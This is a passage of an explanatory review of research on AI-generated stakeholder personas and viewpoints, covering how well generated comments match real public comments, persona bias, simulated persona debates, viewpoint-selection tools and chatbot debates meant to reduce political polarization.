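For the persona version, the models wrote separately as an industry group, a labor union, an advocacy organization, an expert body, a state or local government, a law firm and an individual citizen. Each prompt briefly described the persona. The industry persona, for example, was to focus on "compliance cost, operational feasibility, market effects, and ROI". The researchers then pooled the seven lists.

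| Model | Precision, plain → personas | Recall, plain → personas | Number of claims with personas, relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% → 21.0% | 27.0% → 53.8% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% → 19.8% | 40.4% → 58.7% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% → 20.3% | 37.8% → 60.4% | 3.2 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 45.6% | 0.6 times |

Without personas, only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human claim (precision). Personas raised this share by at most 2.2 points, but they raised recall, the share of human claims that the models matched, by 12 to 27 points. Spangher and colleagues attribute most of the gain in recall to the number of claims. Most of the models wrote three to six times as many with personas as without, which gave them more chances to match a human claim.

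A higher number of claims can't explain the result for Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote about half as many claims with personas and still gained 12 points. For this model, the personas may have helped the claims cover more of what people cared about. The comparison could also understate the effect of personas, because the plain prompt already told models to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts, and a prompt that named no stakeholders might have done worse.

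A more direct test is to check whose claims each persona reproduced. A union persona that worked as intended would mostly match claims that real unions made. Personas matched their own group's claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. Naming the union changed which side the model took but had little effect on which of the real arguments it found.

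Claims that matched no comment may still be useful, despite the low precision. More than half of all the generated claims were on a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that no commenter had made. Some of these could be good points that people missed. Real commenters also make points that nobody else makes, so even a human's precision would be well below 100%. And most people never comment on federal rules, so a dishwasher who has never heard of the comment period might agree with a claim that counts as unmatched.

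Style gives readers little help in telling which generated comments match real ones in content. Spangher and colleagues found human matches for 65–82% of the styles and ways of arguing that the models used, so the comments resemble real ones much more in how they are written than in what they claim.

The benchmark covered three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and two Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models, including the GPT-6 models in the Korean study, might do better. But GPT-5, the most capable of the three OpenAI models, had the lowest precision of the three without personas.

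GPT-5's precision improved most when its prompt included facts taken from real comments on other rules. Precision rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, although recall fell from 37.8% to 28.6%. This fits the experiments on human perspective-taking, in which people also needed information more than an instruction to imagine another person's view. Telling a model to sound informed is a poor substitute for giving it information. In a side experiment, an instruction to write legally grounded comments led to statute citations in 86% of claims, compared with 16% of human claims, but Spangher and colleagues think many of the citations were probably made up.

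### What goes missing

The generated claims were more moderate than the human ones. Only 5.1% of GPT-5-mini's claims were outright objections to a provision, compared with 30.4% of human claims, while 86% were requests for a modification, compared with 44%. In a debate about the minimum wage, a restaurant owner written with this tendency would ask for a slower phase-in and an exemption for small firms. A reader could conclude that the dispute was about details and not learn that some owners reject the whole idea.

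GPT-5-mini and people also gave different kinds of reasons. About 60% of the model's claims were procedural, such as complaints that a provision was unclear, compared with 16% of human claims. People appealed to values more often (26.6% of their claims, compared with 4.5% of the model's) and argued from lived experience more often (5.8%, compared with 0.8%).

These figures come from the version without personas, but Spangher and colleagues report that the procedural tone and the preference for modification persisted when personas were added. The format could explain some of the difference. GPT-5-mini had to list concrete points about numbered provisions, which encourages procedural remarks, while the human claims came from comments people wrote in whatever form they liked.

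Models can write about experience when the prompt asks for it. Spangher and colleagues also had them write full comments, including on the renewable fuel quotas proposed for 2018. Writing as an ordinary citizen, GPT-5-mini described a soybean-farming family and a local biodiesel plant that had cut shifts. "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town," it wrote. The story is plausible, and some farmers may have lived through something similar, but the model made up these cousins. A reader who takes the sentence for testimony has been misled, because it only illustrates how a policy could affect somebody, whereas in a real comment it would be evidence that the policy did.

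The models' claims also tended to conflict with those of labor unions. When a generated claim and a real one addressed the same point, the researchers counted how often both took the same side. GPT-4o-mini without personas agreed with government commenters in 68% of such cases and with unions in 38%. GPT-5's rates were closer, at 66% and 61%. Agreement was lowest, or tied for lowest, with unions in nine of ten runs (five models, each with and without personas).

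Adding the seven personas, one of which was a union, changed the OpenAI models' agreement with unions by at most five percentage points. Agreement rose from 26% to 44% for the larger Llama model and fell from 46% to 36% for the smaller one. About three-quarters of the union claims concerned safety, a subject on which the models were less likely to agree with commenters of any kind. This explains roughly half of the gap in agreement between unions and other commenters.

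It's less clear that the models are more biased against unions than people are, because other human commenters also tend to disagree with unions. When Spangher and colleagues took human claims from other rulemakings at the same agency, these agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23–36% of the time. The paper's main text concludes that models still disagree with unions more than people do, while its appendix concludes that they don't. A proper test would compare models and people on the same rules, but the human data included only six same-rule comparisons involving unions. Either way, the viewpoints a reader gets from a union persona will often differ from what unions say.

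### Exaggerated differences between groups

Persona prompts can also make groups look further apart than they are. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as a man or as a woman and rate, from 1 to 6, how likely news claims were to harm some demographic groups more than others. They compared the gap between the two personas' ratings with the gap between real men's and women's ratings of the same 160 claims.

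Male and female personas disagreed more than real men and women did on most topics, including health and science, where the researchers had expected men and women to largely agree. A prompt that mentioned the gender twice, at the start and just before the answer, usually exaggerated the disagreement more than one that mentioned it once. On claims about abortion, for example, the gap between the personas exceeded the gap between real people by 0.56 on a standardized scale with the prompt that mentioned gender twice, and by 0.24 with the other. The repetition may have caused this, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

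The human ratings came from only 27 people, and women supplied less than a third of them. The result is also specific to one old model. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) tested more models on the same claims and found that personas could overstate or understate the gap between men's and women's ratings. On abortion, the ratings of real men and women differed by about 0.95 points (a figure implied by the paper's results). The gap between the personas was 2.09 points in a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.27 in a January 2024 version, and only 0.07 in GPT-4. Llama 3, Mistral Large and Amazon's Titan also understated the human gap.

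A designer therefore can't correct for a known bias with an instruction such as telling the model to tone down group differences. The same instruction would help with one model and make another worse, and a model update could reverse the problem even if the prompt stayed the same. A model that exaggerates the differences would lead readers to think men and women disagree about morality far more than they do, while one that flattens them would give readers the same opinion twice. A user who sees only the two paragraphs can't tell which has happened.

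### Personas that debate one another

Some designers also have the personas argue, hoping to learn how real stakeholders might respond to each other. Jang and colleagues put six personas in a simulated discussion, three on each side of a policy question, and had each speak once in each of three rounds. The personas increasingly answered one another's points and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides.

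Most of this movement didn't depend on the discussion. In a control condition, each persona went through the same three rounds but saw only its own earlier statements. For five of the six models, the rooms' average final split was nearly the same as when the personas could read everyone's contributions. Two other models, acting as judges, rated these monologues at least as highly as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. A one-line reminder of their starting position stopped most of the personas from changing sides.

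The nuclear case can be compared with a real three-day deliberation, after which 59.2% of the participants who took a side wanted to resume construction, almost exactly the same share as just before it. The simulated discussions ended with 31–49% for resuming, so in all six models the majority opposed it. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations and moderators. But the personas also reacted oddly to the source of an argument. In every model, fewer of them changed sides when an argument came from "another participant" than when the same argument had no source. When the researchers presented it as the persona's own earlier statement, 81–93% switched.

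If a simulated dishwasher persuades a simulated restaurant owner, that is poor evidence that a real dishwasher could persuade a real owner. The transcript may still contain arguments worth reading, but a tool could probably get many of them with less computation by prompting each persona for additional views.

### Can a viewpoint be useful without being representative?

A defender of generated viewpoints could accept all of these results but argue that they don't matter for helping readers think through an issue. A reader considering the minimum wage needs to know that a higher wage might lead owners to cut shifts, and can judge that argument without knowing how many owners would make it. Jang and colleagues similarly advise against using personas to predict what a public thinks, but suggest that personas could help surface arguments for people to consider.

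If the aim is to add considerations to a reader's list, recall matters more than precision. GPT-5's seven personas covered 60% of what real commenters said, compared with 38% for the plain prompt. It doesn't matter much to the reader whether the higher coverage came from better role-playing or just from more text.

With personas, however, GPT-5 wrote about 166 claims per rulemaking, and roughly 130 of them matched nothing a commenter had said. Most readers won't read that many, so a tool has to select a few claims per stakeholder, and its selection rule will determine what readers see. If it picks the claims that sound most reasonable, it will probably leave out even more of the outright opposition.

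The reply is weaker when the tool attaches a stakeholder's name to the text. A paragraph headed "Restaurant owner" implies both that the argument is worth considering and that owners hold it. Readers can judge for themselves whether the argument is worth considering, but they have to take it on trust that owners hold it. A designer could avoid this by leaving out the names, or by writing "an owner might object that" and linking, where possible, to something a real owner said.

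Even without names, a list can mislead through what it leaves out. The gaps in the generated comments followed a pattern, with too little opposition, too few appeals to values and almost no experience. A reader who relied on such lists on issue after issue would keep missing the same kinds of reasons. Random gaps would do little harm, because other sources would probably fill them.

Little research has tested whether generated arguments work well enough for this more modest purpose. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys recorded opinions but not reasons, so they couldn't check whether the generated arguments reflected those of real Koreans. *DOCKET* comes closer to such a check, but only for people who comment on federal rules. A more direct test would be to show restaurant owners the paragraphs written in their name and ask which claims they would make themselves and what is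 missing.

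## Reading several generated viewpoints

Generated viewpoints can broaden a reader's view only if she opens them, reads them and takes something in, however many real arguments they contain. Researchers have used interviews, written comments, eye-tracking and a quiz to study whether readers do this. The findings from the interviews and comments are encouraging, but those from the eye-tracking and the quiz are less so.

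### Five perspectives on one bill

In the AI-Voyager study, Gaikwad and colleagues let each participant choose among five perspectives for one bill but not for the other. The bills were a New York law on the automated tools that public bodies use in employment decisions and a North Carolina proposal to license and regulate chatbots that handle health information. Participants imagined volunteering for a community organization that wanted a plain-language explanation. They read each bill for three minutes before they could use the AI, then had seven minutes to answer five questions about the bill.

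The Civilian perspective covered everyday effects, the AI Developer covered implementation and failures, the Policymaker covered legal mechanisms, and the Philosopher covered rights and fairness. A fifth, called the Alignment Agent, covered tools and public services that the bill could support. These perspectives are closer to professional angles than to stakeholders in a dispute. For example, a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool would be grouped with everyone else under the Civilian perspective.

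Most participants preferred having the perspectives, although the paper doesn't report how many. They said the perspectives helped them consider more issues without finding each one themselves. One thought they could have reached most of the points with enough time, "but it cuts down on the time." Others saw an advantage in the general analysis. One said that working without perspectives "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more," and another worried that ready-made perspectives would sort issues into "buckets" and "restrict thinking."

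If readers would have found the same points alone, the perspectives saved them time without broadening their views. In practice the difference may not matter much, since few people will spend an extra hour on a bill, but it does matter for Gaikwad and colleagues' conclusion that the perspectives widened what participants considered. Two of the five questions were about who the law might affect and how different groups might disagree about it. Counting the groups and reasons in the answers would have given each condition a score for breadth. The paper and its appendix report no such count, so the conclusion rests on interviews and other remarks.

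Six of the 24 sessions were pilots that followed earlier versions of the procedure, and in two of those the participants wrote their answers and had less time with the AI. The researchers asked everyone in the perspectives condition to try several perspectives, so the study can't show how many people would open without being asked.

The reasons people gave for their choices suggest that many readers may pick a stakeholder mostly for the reading level, and that not many may be looking for a view unlike their own. Several used the Civilian perspective because it was easier to read. One said it "put it in layman's terms," which suited a task that called for plain language. Another chose it "because I am a civilian." Only some wanted a different view, such as the participant who picked the AI Developer for that reason.

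Citations reassured participants more than they informed them. One participant described the citations as a way to cross-check the answers, then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." Checking would have helped with only part of the text, because a citation to the bill can confirm what a provision requires but not that AI developers would object to it.

### Personas and other aids to reflection

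*Help Me Reflect* (Yeo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, did count what people produced. Participants wrote comments on a mock discussion forum about whether violent video games contribute to youth violence, and a button offered them help that GPT-3.5 had written in advance. For the persona version, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to invent people with different perspectives on the topic, each with a name, an age and an occupation.

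In a first study, 12 university students tried five kinds of help and ranked them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Personas had the highest average rank, at 4.17, and metaphors had the lowest, at 1.83. The researchers then recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups. One group got personas, another got short stories, a third got questions about their own past experiences, and the control group wrote without help. Two coders scored the comments, and the researchers removed three outliers, leaving 117.

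| Average per comment | No help | Personas | Stories | Questions about one's past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct arguments | 2.72 | 3.60 | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| Distinct themes | 2.55 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Share that covered both sides | 24% | 70% | 54% | 30% |
| Share that expressed an opinion | 48% | 93% | 68% | 73% |

People with personas covered about 1.2 more themes than people without help (d ≈ 0.9) and were far more likely to write about both sides. They also wrote more arguments, but the differences in argument count among the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). With about 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to tell whether personas increase the number of arguments.

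Questions about people's own past, which contained nobody else's viewpoint, raised the number of themes as much as the personas did. Getting people to stop and think may be enough to produce extra themes, so crediting the personas with all of them would overstate their effect. The personas did add balance, since only 30% of the comments in the past-experience group covered both sides.

Some of that balance came from the design. Yeo and colleagues alternated positive and negative personas, and participants could keep them open while writing, so a person could produce a two-sided comment by paraphrasing one persona from each side. That might still be a good outcome for the forum, but it doesn't show that the writer could explain both sides the next day. The AI-Voyager study hid the AI before the questions, and combining that procedure with Yeo and colleagues' scoring would have answered this.

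The control group also had no AI text, and a neutral summary of the research on video games might have produced equally balanced comments. The story group is the closest comparison, because the stories came from the same model and also presented different views. The persona group scored higher than the story group on every measure in the table, but none of those differences was significant.

These results all come from short texts by an old model on one topic. Yeo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deliberativeness*, extended such prompts beyond text and found that each medium affected the quality of deliberation differently, so the results in the table may not apply to a persona in another medium.

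### Readers choose personas who agree with them

People can find opposing arguments without a language model, by using a search engine to look up what others have written for and against a proposal. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 personas with such a search engine, which is a harder test for the personas than a comparison with having nothing to read. Each of the 40 participants explored four topics with ArgumentSearch, which lists passages from the web in "pro" and "con" columns, and four other topics with a debate among the personas. The topics included universal basic income and whether schools should ban TikTok.

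The debate tool proposed personas with different professions, which users could edit, replace or delete. The personas then took turns responding to one another, in at most 200 words per turn. An eye-tracker recorded how long participants looked at each argument. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether the debate would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes.

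They scored attention as the share that went to opposing arguments, after dividing the time on each side by the number of personas on that side:

attention score = opposing time per opposing persona ÷ (opposing time per opposing persona + agreeing time per agreeing persona)

A score above 0.5 means a participant looked longer at the average opposing persona than at the average agreeing one. The mean was 0.52 for the debate and 0.54 for the search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants didn't change their beliefs more after the debate either, and the median change was zero for both systems. The main comparison had usable data from 37 people, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so either system could still have a smaller advantage.

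On average, people picked 0.91 fewer personas who disagreed with them than personas who agreed (p = 0.002). This result is more informative than the attention score, which doesn't reflect the imbalance because it divides each side's reading time by the number of personas on that side. If a supporter of basic income picks three supportive personas and one critic, and reads each for 30 seconds, her score is 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 0.5. That score indicates perfect balance, although she spent only a quarter of her time on the critic.

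Shi and colleagues also excluded the trials in which a participant had looked at only one side. They explain that the participant had picked personas from only one side in these trials, and that including them would be unfair because the search engine always displayed both. But in these trials the debate tool failed most completely to show people an opposing view, so a designer who wants to know what happens when users can choose their own personas should count them.

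In the interviews, many participants said they had deliberately looked for both sides. One reported having "tried to equalize the number of people who supported and opposed." That participant may well have done this, but according to the logs, the group as a whole didn't. This is another reason to treat the AI-Voyager interviews with some caution.

People who selected more opposing personas moved further from their original position (correlation 0.38). This might mean that reading opposing personas persuades people, but it might equally mean that people who were already unsure were more willing to pick them. An experiment that assigned personas at random could separate these explanations.

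The paper's abstract makes a more positive claim, that the debate had a "buffering effect" for people prone to confirmation bias. These people generally paid less attention to opposing arguments, and this pattern looked weaker with the debate tool. But the difference between the systems wasn't significant on either measure of attention (p = 0.085 and 0.150), so the effect should be tested in a new, larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

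The debates may still have broadened some participants' views. People could have learned new reasons without changing their minds or looking longer at the other side, and Shi and colleagues didn't count the reasons participants could give afterwards. The two systems also differed in several ways at once, including how much text they displayed and whether a person had written it.

A tool could stop users from avoiding their critics by having every persona respond to every message, but that makes more work for the user. In *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in a pilot of StanceLab, a prototype for working out a position before joining an online discussion. Six students and developers each used a single chatbot for one task and three parallel personas for another. The personas were an Interviewer who asked questions, a Mentor who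 organized the user's thoughts and an Opponent who challenged them.

Three of the six participants said that dealing with several replies at once took effort. One said it felt "a bit like having to talk to three people at once." Another said that, for personal topics, it was like posting on Facebook and "being publicly judged." Participants valued a persona's reply when it exposed a gap in their thinking, and one such reply could be more useful than the other two combined. Some wanted the system to merge the replies before they had to answer. That would save effort but could also hide the disagreement that made separate personas useful. The pilot can't show which mode works better, because it had only six participants and the two modes covered different topics.

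### Letting the system choose

If users pick agreeable personas and find it tiring to answer every persona, the tool can choose a few for them. It then needs a way to select viewpoints that differ usefully from the user's own. Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *How Different, or Different How?* They used arguments about hunting that people had posted on a debate website, so the experiment tests selection separately from any flaws in generated text.

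The simpler method gives each viewpoint a single score from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The other records a stance (for, neutral or against) on each of several concepts within the issue. An invented example with three opponents of a minimum wage rise shows what the single score leaves out.

| Stance toward | Reader | Restaurant owner | Shopkeeper | Critic of state control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
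| Low-paid workers | for | for | for | neutral |
| Small firms | neutral | for | for | neutral |
| Government rules on pay | for | neutral | neutral | against |
| *Single score for the wage rise* | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the single score, all three opponents are 3 points away from the reader, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The concept-level method counts the concepts on which two people differ and multiplies by two. The factor of two comes from how the method stores stances. A move from "for" to "neutral" counts as much as a move from "for" to "against." All three opponents differ from the reader on two concepts, so each is at a distance of 4, but this method also records that they differ from her in different ways.

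Both methods then follow the same steps:

1. The user writes down her own view, and a language model converts it into a score or a set of stances.
2. The system sets a maximum distance for the session, based on how thoroughly earlier participants had answered at each distance.
3. Among the viewpoints within that distance, it shows the one that adds the most stances the user hasn't yet seen. If several add equally many, it shows the closest.
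4. It repeats the third step until the user has seen five viewpoints.

If the reader has just seen the restaurant owner's view, the shopkeeper's would add nothing new because his stances are identical. The critic of state control would add three new stances, so the concept-level method ranks the critic higher. A method that uses a single score would count neither view as new, because both score 2, the same as the restaurant owner's.

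The single-score method therefore runs out of new scores to show. When a participant's score was 3 and the maximum distance was 1, the system showed a viewpoint with a score of 3, then one each with 2 and 4, and then two more with 3. Ten of the 31 single-score sessions went exactly this way. Across all 31, 53% of the viewpoints had the same score as the participant's own view, so by the system's own measure they weren't the alternatives it was built to show.

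For hunting, the researchers used five concepts, including hunters and outdoor activity, with three possible stances on each, which makes 15 pairs of a concept and a stance. The five viewpoints in a session covered an average of 11.0 of these pairs with the single-score method and 13.7 with the concept-level method. Participants saw all 15 in one of 31 single-score sessions and in 22 of 32 concept-level sessions.

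The researchers also simulated every possible starting position, which confirmed that the result didn't depend on who took part. The concept-level method's advantage was small when the system could show only viewpoints close to the user's own (9.1 pairs versus 8.3), and larger when it could show distant ones (15 versus 12.7).

The concept-level method almost has to produce higher coverage, because its third step selects for those pairs. Higher coverage shows that the method works as designed, but not that readers benefit, which the experiment also tested.

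### Being shown a view and understanding it

After reading each viewpoint, the 63 people who completed the study answered five questions in writing, starting with what the person was saying and ending with what common ground they shared. Each participant wrote 25 answers, averaging about 30 words. Each then labeled one of the five viewpoints, picked at random by the system, as for, neutral or against on each of the five concepts.

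Participants in the single-score group labeled about 2.2 of the five concepts correctly (43.9%), and those in the concept-level group labeled about 2.4 correctly (48.7%), compared with 1.7 (33.3%) from guessing. The odds of a correct label were 1.22 times as high in the concept-level group, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 2.06, so the data are compatible with either a moderate harm or a substantial benefit. The study had enough participants to detect only a large effect, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good for understanding.

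Both groups scored low, which is more striking than the small difference between them. Some of the errors may be due to flaws in the test. A program assigned the labels that were counted as correct, and when the researchers labeled the viewpoints a second time, the labels differed for 62% of the stances first labeled neutral, compared with 12% of the others. One of the five concepts was "good," and it isn't obvious what it means for an argument about hunting to be neutral toward that. Participants may also have understood a viewpoint but then confused it with one of the other four, so the test measured memory as well as understanding.

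Scores rise when the doubtful neutral cases are left out, but they are still too low to suggest good understanding. On concepts where both the participant and the viewpoint took a side, participants were right 55% of the time (101 of 185). They did about as well when they disagreed with the viewpoint (51%) as when they agreed with it (56%), though only 43 of the answers involved disagreement.

There is also no clear sign that participants made errors by substituting their own opinion for the other person's. When a participant's stance on a concept differed from the one in the viewpoint, one of the two possible wrong answers was the participant's own stance. Participants gave that answer in 44 of 83 errors (53%), close to the 47% expected by chance. Epley and colleagues found that people imagining someone else's view start from their own, but people who have just read that view may make errors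 for other reasons, such as forgetting it.

Readers may find more distant viewpoints harder to understand. In the concept-level group, the odds of a correct label fell by about a third with each additional concept on which the participant and the viewpoint differed. This analysis was unplanned and covered only 29 people, and the single-score group showed no such pattern. If the effect is real, a system that selects for novelty will tend to choose the viewpoints its users are most likely to misread. It could compensate by showing fewer viewpoints and allowing more time for each. Participants who spent longer on their answers reconstructed the viewpoint better, though they may have just been more careful.

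How a reader engages with a viewpoint could matter more than which viewpoint she reads. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares two ways of preparing people for a policy discussion. Reflecting alone made participants less overconfident about how much they knew, but didn't improve the discussion that followed. Talking with an AI that occasionally asked probing questions increased their empathy for and understanding of the other side, and led to a better discussion. The AI questioned participants' own thinking, so the benefit didn't depend on reading generated viewpoints.

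Tarvirdians and colleagues also asked questions, but they asked the same five regardless of what the participant had written. A participant who misread a viewpoint in her first answer got no correction and carried the mistake through the next four. Because both groups answered the same questions, the experiment can't show whether the questions helped. A natural next step would be to compare fixed questions, questions that respond to the reader's mistakes, and no questions.

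Suppose a reader uses a tool to see how a dishwasher, an owner and a customer might view the minimum wage. The tool's logs could show that she opened all three paragraphs, and a coverage score could show that they represented every major position, but she could still be wrong about half of what the owner thinks. Checking this requires hiding the paragraphs, asking her to describe the owner's position, and comparing her answer with the text. Of the persona and viewpoint tools in these experiments, only the one built by Tarvirdians and colleagues has been tested this way, and it used viewpoints from people rather than generated ones.

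## Debating a political issue with a chatbot

Someone reading several generated viewpoints can skim the ones she dislikes. In a debate with a chatbot, she has to answer the opposing view, or argue for it herself if she takes the other side. Either task should make her engage with that view more than reading does. But most researchers who have tested such debates wanted to reduce political hostility, so they measured how people felt about their opponents and whether people changed their opinions. They seldom measured whether people could explain more of the issue afterwards.

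### Hearing the opposing case or writing it

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 527 US Republicans and Democrats argued for either their own side of a political issue or the other side. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and played an outspoken acquaintance at a party. The chatbot opened with a provocative remark on an issue such as voting by mail, and the participant had to argue against it. A supporter of voting by mail who was assigned her own side faced a chatbot that attacked it, while one assigned the other side had to argue against a chatbot that defended it. The remaining 58 participants wrote an essay alone.

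| Task | What the participant writes | What the participant reads |
|---|---|---|
| Own side, with the chatbot | Her own case | The opposing case |
| Other side, with the chatbot | The opposing case | Her own case |
| Own side, essay | Her own case | Nothing |
| Other side, essay | The opposing case | Nothing |

Half of the chatbot conditions were adversarial debates and half were collaborative discussions. In half of each type, the chatbot offered a £1 bonus for good arguments. The median dialogue took 16 minutes. Participants who passed the quality checks could return 14 days later for the same task on a new topic, and 350 did. Participants believed they were supplying opinions for AI training, so they had little reason to give the answers the researchers hoped for.

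The main outcome was how much more favorably participants rated people who agreed with them on the issue than people who disagreed, a form of affective polarization based on opinions instead of parties. Zhu and colleagues also asked about empathy, meaning how well participants felt they understood the other side at that moment. They predicted that arguing the other side would work better, as it has in classroom debates, but found the reverse.

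| Outcome | Own side vs. other side, both with the chatbot | Own side, chatbot vs. essay | Other side, chatbot vs. essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | Fell more (d = 0.21) | Fell more, but possibly by chance (d = 0.33, p = 0.058) | No clear difference (d = 0.08) |
| Opinion on the issue | Moved further toward the other side (d = 0.20) | Moved further (d = 0.43) | No clear difference |
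| Momentary empathy | Higher, but possibly by chance (p = 0.053) | Higher (d = 0.74) | Lower (d = 0.53) |

The comparison between the two sides is the most reliable because it includes all 469 chatbot users. The differences are small, but they are evidence that people's views soften more, at least at first, when they hear the opposing case from a chatbot than when they have to argue it against one.

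The comparisons with essays are much less certain. If the 58 essay writers were split evenly, comparing each group of 29 with about 235 chatbot users would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about d = 0.55 or larger. The p-value for the drop in empathy (0.024) implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.07 to 0.99, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. Zhu and colleagues also didn't adjust their p-values for the number of outcomes they tested. When they pooled both sides, the chatbot was not significantly better than the essays at reducing affective polarization or raising empathy.

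The largest effect in the table, 0.74 for empathy, is also less impressive than it looks. People who wrote an essay for their own side neither read nor wrote any of the opposing case, so almost any exposure to it could have helped them understand it better. The experiment had no group that only read the chatbot's arguments, without a conversation. Such a group might have done about as well, at least on opinions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that a six-turn conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved opinions little more than a single generic message did. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) likewise found no significant difference between a chatbot and static text.

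### Why arguing the other side did less

Zhu and colleagues suspect that the chatbot kept people from persuading themselves, which people often do when they argue against their own view without AI. A supporter of postal voting who tries to argue that mail ballots invite fraud gets an immediate rebuttal that she already agrees with. She may learn more about why the objection fails than about why anyone believes it. People who wrote the essay got no rebuttal, which would explain why they reported more empathy than those who made the same case to the chatbot.

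The table also suggests that writing the opposing case alone produced at least as much momentary empathy as hearing it from the chatbot. If a larger study confirmed this, the main problem with arguing the other side would be the fluent opponent rather than the writing.

Zhu and colleagues also used a model to classify what people wrote, and found that 17.3% of the participants told to argue the other side never argued against the chatbot. They kept these people in the main analysis, which probably made the effects of the task look smaller. Removing them would have introduced a different bias, since people willing to play devil's advocate may already be more open-minded. An analysis limited to those who followed the instructions showed a similar pattern but had less statistical power.

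The researchers estimate that about 15% of the additional fall in affective polarization from hearing the opposing case is consistent with people changing their opinion on the issue. The rest might come from the chatbot's willingness to engage with what participants said, or from participants discovering that opponents have better reasons than the stereotype suggests. That discovery would mean they learned something about the other side, but the experiment didn't test what they learned.

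Debates between people have had somewhat different results. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 people from university participant pools and courses argue for their own or the opposite side of an issue. Participants either debated each other by anonymous chat or only wrote a statement. To win the main bonus, they had to get judges both to prefer their argument and to believe they held the view.

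Writing for the opposite side increased warmth toward people who disagreed by 0.45 standard deviations, but the gain was no longer detectable at a follow-up two to six weeks later. The effect of debating from the opposite side was still detectable then (0.37). Debaters had 25 minutes to prepare and faced a fellow participant who was probably less fluent than GPT-5.1, and either difference could explain why the opponent did less damage. The contrast between debating and writing is weak evidence, because the researchers held all the debates before the writing sessions instead of randomly assigning people to one or the other, and only 52 people took part in the writing sessions.

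*Devil’s AI-vocate* (Weber, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by one of Zhu's co-authors, describes a more personal version of the task. Participants argue against a "digital twin", a language model that voices their own stance on a divisive issue. The aim is to reduce animosity and increase empathy without changing participants' opinions. The abstract reports no results.

A twin could work better than a generic opponent because the user would have to answer the reasons she finds convincing instead of the standard ones for her side. But if Zhu and colleagues are right about fluent rebuttals, a twin that states her reasons better than she could might make the problem worse. A designer could try having the user finish the opposing case before the twin replies.

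### Empathy two weeks later

Arguing the other side may have had a delayed benefit. Zhu and colleagues had participants fill in the IRI-PT, a self-report scale of everyday perspective-taking, before and after each session. The scores of those who argued the other side with the chatbot did not change significantly during either session, but rose by 0.58 points (p = 0.029) between the end of the first session and the start of the second. The scale normally spans 28 points.

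The researchers compare this to a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people forget their reasons for dismissing it faster than they forget the message. In this case, participants would have forgotten the chatbot's rebuttals but remembered the arguments they wrote themselves.

The evidence for this idea is thin. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance, and it covered several periods for each side. A third of the participants didn't return for the second session. The rise was significantly larger than among the essay writers, but that comparison included only 10 of them. From the first questionnaire to the last, neither side's scores changed significantly.

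The scale is another problem. People who argued their own side gained 0.44 points on it within the first session, which more likely reflects a brief change in how they saw themselves than new habits. The same could be true of the later rise. Asking participants two weeks later to explain the other side's case would show whether any effect had lasted.

### The chatbot's manner

In Zhu's debates, the chatbot used phrases such as "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. In the discussions, it used phrases such as "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground. Among people who argued the other side, discussion reduced affective polarization more than debate did (d = 0.26) and left momentary empathy higher (d = 0.27). A chatbot that asks what it has missed leaves more room for the user's unfamiliar arguments than one that keeps rebutting them. For people who argued their own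 side, the chatbot's manner made no significant difference.

The bonus had less effect. When it was available, people arguing the other side reported somewhat more empathy (d = 0.28), but their affective polarization didn't fall further. Since the study already paid the equivalent of $24 an hour, another £1 may not have mattered much.

Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested manner more thoroughly for people defending their own views. In two experiments with 1,035 US adults in total, participants discussed whichever of four issues they held the most extreme opinion on, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. They knew they were talking to an AI and had to send at least six messages. GPT-4o-mini argued against them in one of these styles:

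- The blunt version avoided hedges and didn't acknowledge the participant's points.
- The receptive version, which only the first experiment included, hedged and acknowledged them.
- The listening version was receptive and also ended its messages with listening behaviors such as questions about the participant's view.

A control group had a pleasant chat with the model about firefighters.

The chatbot's style made no difference to how far opinions moved. Across both experiments combined, people who debated either the listening chatbot (d = 0.27) or the blunt one (d = 0.28) ended up closer to the middle of the scale than the control group. In the first experiment alone, the differences between the groups weren't significant. The counterarguments seem to have been enough to moderate opinions, however the chatbot phrased them.

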